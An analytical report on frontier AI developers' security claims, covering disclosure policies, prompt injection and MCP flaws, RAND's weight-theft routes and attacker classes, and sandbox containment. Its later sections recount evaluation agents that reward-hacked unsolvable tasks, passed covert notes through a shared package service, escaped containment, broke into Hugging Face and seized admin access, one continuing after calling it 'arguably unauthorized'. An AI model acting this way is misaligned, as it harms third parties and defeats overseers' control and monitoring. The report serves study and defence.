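Outsiders often find flaws before the developer does, so they need somewhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no established policy at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The companies most consistently accepted reports of flaws in data access and authorisation, and of ways to copy a model, and most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. Most of these companies don't train frontier models, so the figures show how low the general standard is. Having a policy is therefore a very modest requirement for a frontier developer.

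The terms of a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, are more informative than its size. Google launched a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000, and had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. The programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

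There is a reasonable case for excluding prompt injection from a bug bounty, because a bounty works best when each report leads to a specific repair, which prompt injection may not allow. But the buyer of an agent then can't treat the bounty as evidence that people are looking for the attacks most relevant to that agent. The buyer may want to ask Google whether it pays for reports of injections that lead to stolen data.

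A slow first reply to a vulnerability report may be a sign of an overloaded team. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, October 2026) reported that large technology companies were receiving floods of poorly researched, AI-generated reports, which made real vulnerabilities harder to find. It is harder to explain by overload why a confirmed serious flaw stays open for months.

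### From report to repair

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company that Google now owns, examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats with DeepSeek's assistant. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it, but outsiders learned little about the repair.

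The logs dated from 6 January, and The Stack dates Wiz's report to 29 January, so the database may have been open for about three weeks. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether someone malicious found it before Wiz did. Wiz's account includes no explanation from DeepSeek of why the database was open or what would prevent a repeat. DeepSeek deserves credit for responding quickly, but leaving a database of users' chats without a password is a basic failure that it could have avoided without any new research.

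Claude Code has a more complete public record. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe flaws that they found for the security firm Check Point. If a programmer opened a malicious project in Claude Code, the project could run commands on the programmer's computer or steal the key to his Anthropic account. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reproduces a timeline that it attributes to Check Point:

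| Reported to Anthropic | Flaw | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | A project's settings could run commands | 26 August | 36 |
| 3 September 2025 | A way around the user's consent | 22 September | 19 |
| 28 October 2025 | A project could steal the account key | 28 December | 61 |

These dates are approximate. The Hacker News (2026) dates the three fixes to September, October and January. On either timeline, Anthropic probably fixed the flaws within the 90 days that many researchers allow before publishing. Check Point published its findings on 25 February 2026 and reported that it had worked closely with Anthropic on the fixes. But the second report came only eight days after the first fix and concerned the same part of the product, so the first repair was probably too narrow.

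Two of the three flaws have numbers in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws. The Hacker News gives CVE-2025-59536 a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and CVE-2026-21852 a score of 5.3. The third flaw also scored 8.7 but has no CVE number, so a company that searches only the catalogue would miss it. Version 2.0.65 and later contain all three fixes, and customers can check which version is on their own computers. DeepSeek's customers could not check for a fix this way because the faulty database was on DeepSeek's servers. Buyers of a hosted product depend on the developer's written explanation, so its absence should count more against the developer.

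### When a developer calls a weakness expected behaviour

Time to repair is not a useful measure when the developer decides that a reported flaw needs no repair. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it. One of its connection methods starts a program on the user's computer. In 2026, the security firm OX Security reported that many products built on MCP let untrusted input influence what this method runs, so attackers could run their own commands.

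Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic considers the default secure and holds the developers who use MCP responsible for cleaning the input. OX wants Anthropic's official programming kits to allow only approved commands, which would protect every product built on them.

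Anthropic reasonably argues that the feature is meant to start programs, and an approved list might break legitimate tools. OX sells security products, and its headline figures are easy to misread. The number of downloads is not the number of vulnerable products, and OX counted about 7,000 exposed servers, far fewer than the 200,000 in its title. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025, so it no longer has sole responsibility for the standard.

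Even so, OX traced more than ten serious flaws, each with its own CVE number, to this design choice. When so many developers make the same mistake with the same component, the component's default is probably part of the cause. Under the secure-by-design principle, the maker should fix that default once instead of expecting every customer to work around it. The refusal therefore counts against Anthropic on claim 3, though less than ignoring the report would have, because Anthropic gave a reason that others can examine and dispute.

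## Judging how well model weights are protected

OpenAI could replace its signing certificates after the attacks on its software suppliers, but a developer can't undo the copying of its model weights. The thief can run the copy on their own computers, where the developer can't switch it off, correct it or see what people ask it. Claim 4 is that the developer protects its weights against a named class of attacker. The class matters because a defence that stops a criminal gang may barely slow down an intelligence agency.

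### Why a theft can't be undone

Many of a hosted model's safeguards are outside the weights. The developer's servers filter out dangerous requests, keep logs that reveal misuse, and enforce bans on abusive customers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The stolen copy will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing.

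The thief also avoids nearly all of the cost of training the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), but he might work that out from the weights.

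Model weights have already leaked. RAND cites press reports about leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and considers at least one of the two to have been a leading model at the time.

The size of the weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so a thief needs time or a fast connection to copy them. Most employees can also do their jobs without reading the whole file.

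### Five classes of attacker and 38 routes

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The table summarises the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Example | Level meant to stop it |
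|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | A hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | A hacker group making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with fewer resources | $1 million | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 |
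| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 |

The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A company that can stop only OC3 attackers therefore relies partly on those states choosing other targets.

RAND also lists 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights. Some are familiar, such as unpatched software, a guessed password or a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others are closer to espionage, such as bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or picking up the electromagnetic signals that leak from computer equipment. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND interviewed 32 experts and looked for a real case of each method, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority. Some of the equipment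 is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

A thief may need only one of these routes, so a company can't make up for a gap in one defense by spending more on another. Strong encryption won't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to decrypt the files. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

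RAND's feasibility ratings for each route are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two state-level ones. Many of those with national security experience said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND warns that its ratings may be too low.

### What SL3 and SL4 ask of a company

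Each security level includes the controls of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly standard good practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware security keys and keeping the weights on servers instead of laptops. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, and SL4 is the first designed to stop states. RAND doesn't price each control, but most of the inconvenience the controls cause is easy to see.

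| | SL3 | SL4 | What staff give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the weights | Only through software that makes copying hard | Specialised hardware on every outside connection, and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Opening the files directly or running any code on them |
| Sensitive actions | Approval by several people, with monitoring by staff and software | A delay that leaves time for review | Speed |
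| Insiders | A programme to detect and report insider threats | Occasional integrity tests of employees, and vetting of investors | Some privacy |
| Premises | Guards or locks at all times, and routine searches for planted devices | No personal devices near the weights | Phones and laptops in some rooms |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Money and simplicity |

The limit on outgoing data works even if every other protection fails. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing. But a service with millions of customers has to send out a lot of text, so its limit can't be very low. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limit. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, and others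 thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting many researchers use the weights through a restricted interface that prevents them from taking a copy.

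Another SL4 control is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use with models.

RAND warns that SL4 requires a company to sacrifice far more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and may require it to change how it sets up its data centres. Experts' opinions about SL4 and SL5 ranged widely, from the view that SL3's controls would stop anybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

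A company could adopt every control on the SL3 list and still not be at SL3, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it can likely stop. RAND describes its lists as an estimate of the minimum, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer that says it has reached SL3 should therefore be able to describe a serious attempt to break into its systems. RAND's SL3 list includes such a test, carried out by an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and a brief that covers insider threats.

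### What Anthropic's ASL-3 covers

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about which thieves it plans to stop. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 covers different attackers from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL-2 security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 should leave a model "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers. A model required ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

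Anthropic (2026) keeps its October 2024 plan for the ASL-3 controls on its policy page. The plan was explicitly non-binding, but it is detailed enough to compare with RAND's list:

- Nobody has standing access to the weights. An employee who needs access gives a reason, uses a hardware authentication device and gets a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary.
- Researchers work with tools that don't give them direct access to the weights.
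- Employees' computers run only approved software.
- Security staff plant fake model weights, so that anyone who touches them triggers an alarm.
- Specialists search the premises for intruders and listening devices.
- Outside teams simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through suppliers.

Most of these controls also appear in RAND's benchmark for SL3. The main difference is how the two treat insiders. RAND's OC3 class of attackers includes a senior member of the research team. Anthropic originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3's scope, but version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 without being able to stop one of the main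 attackers SL3 is designed for.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, records the reasoning in its changelog. In the weapons scenario, large numbers of people use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them didn't change the risk much. In the research scenario, the danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

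The argument about research is sound as far as it goes. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall weights once they are published. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. This doesn't prove that it would otherwise have failed, but an outsider can't rule that out.

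### What the five companies commit to

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for two more dangerous kinds of model: those that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Under the earlier version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required protection against state-level thieves. Anthropic now says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

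Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It does promise to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Competition is a stronger argument against pausing than against protecting weights, because protecting the most capable model from theft is useful whatever rivals do, though less useful if a comparable model is easy to steal elsewhere. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, says the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models.

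OpenAI describes its controls but doesn't name the outside attackers they are meant to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on how fast staff can draw data from unreleased models. The company also screens employees and contractors and monitors them for unusual activity. The framework also serves as a public document under Californian and European AI law.

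OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties stronger security to "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, a model needs security controls once it reaches High in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical. This gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach Critical for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. Any new version should be judged partly on whether it states which attackers OpenAI plans to withstand and which it doesn't, as the commentary recommends.

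Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly RAND level SL2 for models with dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that automate it. Meta promised in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold, and to protect that model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI stated in its August 2025 risk framework that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing.

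| Developer and date of text | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded or left out | What triggers stronger protection | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Attackers without a state behind them (ASL-3) | States, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state | Ability to help with weapons or to automate research | ASL-3 is a promise, SL4 a recommendation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Insiders, but no named class of outsider | None named | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | A policy, plus a description of controls |
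| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Those matching RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Top-priority state operations | Ability in weapons, hacking or AI research | A recommendation |
| Meta, February 2025 | No named class | None named | "Critical" risk | A promise with a cost limit |
| xAI, August 2025 | Attackers without a state behind them | States | None given | A statement about existing security |

The last three rows describe policies from 2025, and companies revise these often, so anyone relying on them should check for newer versions. Anthropic's narrow promise is more useful for judging a developer than OpenAI's longer list of controls, because a successful theft by a criminal gang would clearly break that promise.

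### Where developers stand now

Outsiders tend to place the leading developers at about SL2 to SL3. One example is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published as a story in April 2025. Its fictional leading company starts at SL2, is working towards SL3, and is far from able to stop a determined state. These estimates don't come from inspections, and a forecast about an invented company is weak evidence about any real one.

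The companies' own documents are roughly consistent with that range. Anthropic's plan includes many SL3 controls but doesn't cover the insiders that SL3 is meant to stop. OpenAI's list includes approval by several people, which RAND first expects at SL3. It also includes certifications, which are much weaker evidence of resistance to a skilled thief. Both documents describe controls but don't show whether they work. For both companies, claim 4 is documented for theft by criminals but unsupported for theft by states.

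Anthropic (2026) also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it distinguishes from hard commitments. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a mostly private list of security improvements. An outsider can check whether Anthropic declares this goal met but can't easily check what it did. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

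### The SL5 standard and its timetable

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to change that. In March 2026 it published a preliminary draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, as contributors, but this doesn't imply that they endorse it or that their employers have adopted it.

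The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its central idea is a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights are kept in even more restricted "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Researchers can still experiment quickly elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Nobody may enter the secure areas alone, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

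Some of this may not be practical. The data limit could stop companies from training one model across several distant sites, and that restriction would be expensive for those whose computers are spread out. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also find that current AI chips aren't secure enough. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers don't try to protect against physical attack.

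The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This may be too late for the models that most need it. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before its own target date for hardening security. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The group itself predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, such models will probably arrive before SL5.

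Anthropic's experience shows why companies hesitate to isolate their networks. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed its research on them by four and a half months to work on more immediate improvements. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had not focused on matching physical security. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress from a prototype, but still far from doing its daily research behind an air gap.

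### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Instead of the weights, a thief can sometimes steal algorithmic insights, which are techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A researcher can sometimes explain one in a few sentences. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A competitor that stole several could save years of work if it had the chips and engineers to use them.

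They list 44 routes for stealing insights, most of them from RAND's earlier list. The new ones include secret surveillance, looking over someone's shoulder, and getting researchers or former employees to talk. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally give away secrets at conferences and social events. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent leaks through conversation. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that fewer people know the whole method, but this slows research that depends on open discussion. A company could therefore protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at only the second of five similar levels.

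In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public.

The intrusion shows that someone could access OpenAI's technical discussions, and perhaps its insights. It doesn't refute claim 4, since the weights weren't taken. It isn't good evidence for the claim either, because an intruder who never tried to reach the weights didn't test their protection. The incident is also more than three years old. OpenAI's long silence about it is more relevant today, because outsiders can't judge a company's record if it reports only some of its breaches. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists incident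 reporting among the changes it recommends to OpenAI.

In the other breach, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, without permission in April 2026. Unauthorised access alone doesn't show that anyone stole the model's weights or could have. Someone with access to a hosted model can send it text and read the answers, but the developer can still watch the traffic and cut off the connection. Someone who has copied the weights can keep using them indefinitely.

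The outsiders' access does count against Anthropic's control over who could use a model it had withheld from the public. Such access can also help a thief indirectly, because RAND's 38 routes include training a new model on the original's answers, and an intruder with enough time could collect those answers. Anyone assessing the damage would want to know how many requests the outsiders made, how long Anthropic took to notice, and whether the account or system they used had any path to the weights.

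### Developers that publish their weights

DeepSeek and some other developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, so those weights can't be stolen. RAND leaves such models out of its scheme for this reason. A judge should therefore mark claim 4 as not applicable to a model with published weights instead of failing its developer. The claim still applies to the developer's unreleased models.

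Customers also benefit because they can run the model on their own computers, keep sensitive text away from the developer, and decide when to change versions.

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as having them stolen, but the developer chooses to do it. A developer can fix a dangerous flaw in a hosted model for every customer at once. If the weights are published, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want the flaw will keep the old one. RAND argues that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. The useful evidence is therefore what the developer tested before publishing, including how the model behaves after someone has trained away its refusals.

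## Checking the environment where models are trained and tested

Claim 5 is about containing a model within a developer's systems, whereas claim 4 is about keeping thieves out of them. A developer has to run a new model before anyone knows how it behaves, and can only measure its hacking skills by asking it to attack something. The UK AI Security Institute also identifies new risks that arise during development in its October 2026 paper on best practice.

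The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models under evaluation left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report times many of the events to the minute, Hugging Face published its own account, and METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI chose what to put in its report, but much of it embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable.

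### The environment as OpenAI designed it

Each training or test run had its own container, a walled-off space on a shared computer where the agent could run programs and install software. OpenAI controlled the container's network connection separately and varied the rules by task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled service called WebCache.

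Software packages normally come from public websites. To keep agents from contacting those sites directly, OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet. A single controlled connection is easier to guard than thousands, but because Artifactory was connected to both the agents and the internet, an agent that took control of it could send traffic between them.

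The evaluation behind the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Four other decisions turned out to matter more:

- Many workloads (separate training and testing jobs) could reach the same Artifactory service.
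- Many of them also used the same Artifactory credential.
- OpenAI switched off the safeguards that its products have against dangerous hacking.
- Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, did not run on these evaluations.

ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators think some of them may be impossible. Agents that got stuck started looking for the answers elsewhere. This is reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

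Attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already found the right answers by cheating. They kept attacking because they expected the grader to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check.

### Fifty-four days from the first sighting

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
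|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents on Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Used Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover and took the service offline |
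| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated another alert and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

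OpenAI stopped the evaluation because of an alert that came about 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. The agents had first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so OpenAI had about 46 days after the first sighting, and 14 days after the June alert, to prevent the break-in.

The June alert is the hardest to excuse. A monitoring tool had detected an agent scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

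Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the message board existed, although other people in the company had seen it twice. They treated the problem as a compromised server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog. These were sensible repairs to Artifactory, but agents that had spent weeks looking for ways out were soon running next to it again, and they were back on the internet within a day of the restart.

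In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Green calls OpenAI's July repair a band-aid. Green notes that OpenAI rebuilt the server without patching a publicly known, weeks-old flaw in its operating system. On 19 July, agents used a flaw of that kind to help them take control of the research cluster.

### The damage

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took credentials for the company's cloud services and messaging platform, copied some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a response that took a day would have been too slow to prevent it.

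Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face also checked its published software and found it clean. Its own defences had failed too, because the agents got in through flaws in how it processed datasets. It has since fixed those flaws. Hugging Face still detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

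The agents also stored stolen material in an account belonging to a customer of another, unnamed company. They took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but did not breach Modal's underlying platform.

Inside OpenAI, the agents gained access to authentication tokens for the systems that store the company's cloud secrets and manage its permissions. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used for messages. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

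By the standard set out earlier, this refutes claim 5 for OpenAI's research environment as it stood in July 2026.

### The four choices against two old principles

A package service only needs to fetch packages from a few approved sources, but OpenAI's could be made to contact arbitrary addresses, which broke the principle of least privilege. The design was also weak on defence in depth, because blocking a container's direct internet access did little good while the container could still reach a service that had internet access. An internal store of preloaded packages would not have needed a live connection, though someone would have had to add each missing package.

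The shared credential was a worse choice because it gained OpenAI little beyond convenience. Agents working on different tasks were supposed to be isolated from each other, but the credential let them write files that the others could read. They used it to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw. If each run had received its own download-only credential, agents could not have passed notes to each other this way, and investigators could have traced each action to a particular run. Even the rebuilt service let agents create folders without a credential, and they used the folder names as messages.

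Switching off the product safeguards is easier to defend. A test of hacking ability is useless if a filter stops the model from hacking, and a developer that never runs such tests will not know how well its model can hack before releasing it. But switching off these safeguards makes the other protections more important. The agents in this test had the fewest restrictions on their behaviour and the most reason to attack whatever was around them, so their environment should have been the most isolated in the company.

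OpenAI has no such excuse for leaving out monitors, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't lower the agent's score. It had used monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, the uses it considered riskiest, but not on these evaluations. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. Even so, the agents were very open about what they were doing, and one continued the attack on Hugging Face after writing that it was "arguably unauthorized".

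### How far OpenAI's defence holds

OpenAI makes three arguments in its defence. First, the agents combined previously unknown flaws in software supplied by another company, in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. Second, the controls balanced security against usefulness, given how OpenAI understood the threat at the time. Third, the incident required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in.

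The first argument has some merit, because no customer can patch a flaw that nobody has discovered, and the agents found several in Artifactory. But least privilege and defence in depth are supposed to limit what an attacker gains from such a flaw. OpenAI now accepts this. In its technical report, it recommends several independent controls for each security objective and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

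The second argument is fair for April but weakens with each later date. In the spring, a developer could perhaps have believed that models would not work together for weeks to get out of a test. By the end of May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent on the message board and had forbidden internet access. By 5 July, incident responders knew that agents had taken over a central service. OpenAI understood the threat poorly at the time partly because it had not passed on what its own staff had seen.

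The combination of events was also not very surprising. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had then given it tasks that no model had solved. The pressure to find a way around the tasks was foreseeable, even though the exact route was hard to predict.

Green's account makes the incident look much more like an ordinary failure of isolation and follow-up, and the evidence mostly supports him. The kind of attacker was new, but shared credentials, over-connected services, slow patching and alerts that nobody follows up are familiar causes of breaches at ordinary companies. This counts against OpenAI, because standard precautions would have made the attack much harder. It is also mildly encouraging, because developers can take precautions such as giving each job a separate password without first solving AI alignment.

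OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In its August account, the company names weak escalation as a contributing cause, which is more useful to an outsider than blaming everything on unknown flaws.

### The August repairs and the September escape

In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory and other shared services from its research environment and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer more strongly than containers do. Two independent sets of network controls surround those machines, designed so that one compromised service can't open a path to the internet.

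The company made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in an evaluation. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The default for these alerts is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff had apparently needed a reason to stop.

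On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The new system's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

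Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but the barriers had failed again, and the stop came about two hours later than the 30-minute rule would suggest. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* made the stronger claim in its headline that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

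This second escape did far less harm than the first, but it still refutes claim 5, because OpenAI had just repaired the environment that failed. A judge should establish when the claim applies and which version of the environment the developer's evidence describes.

### Offline training and the 35-second halt

By late October, OpenAI had moved to a stricter design. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes "an offline world" for training, protected by several layers of isolation. Teams of the company's strongest models attack these layers to look for weaknesses. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

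These findings count in OpenAI's favor because they show that it is testing its barriers with a capable attacker and is willing to publish failures. But they also show that even a hardened layer can fail, so the claim depends on whether an agent can get through all the layers before anyone notices.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into an experiment. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from stored permissions that the servers have not yet rechecked, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The models also stop if the system itself fails, which is the safer default but means that a fault in it can interrupt a lot of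 research.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone decides to stop the run, and in the Hugging Face incident the decision was the slow part. A 35-second switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff decided to let the run continue. It might have helped on 20 September, if staff spent most of those two and a half hours trying to stop the job rather than deciding whether to. A second November measure addresses the delay in deciding. When monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, software automatically stops the job and alerts the security team.

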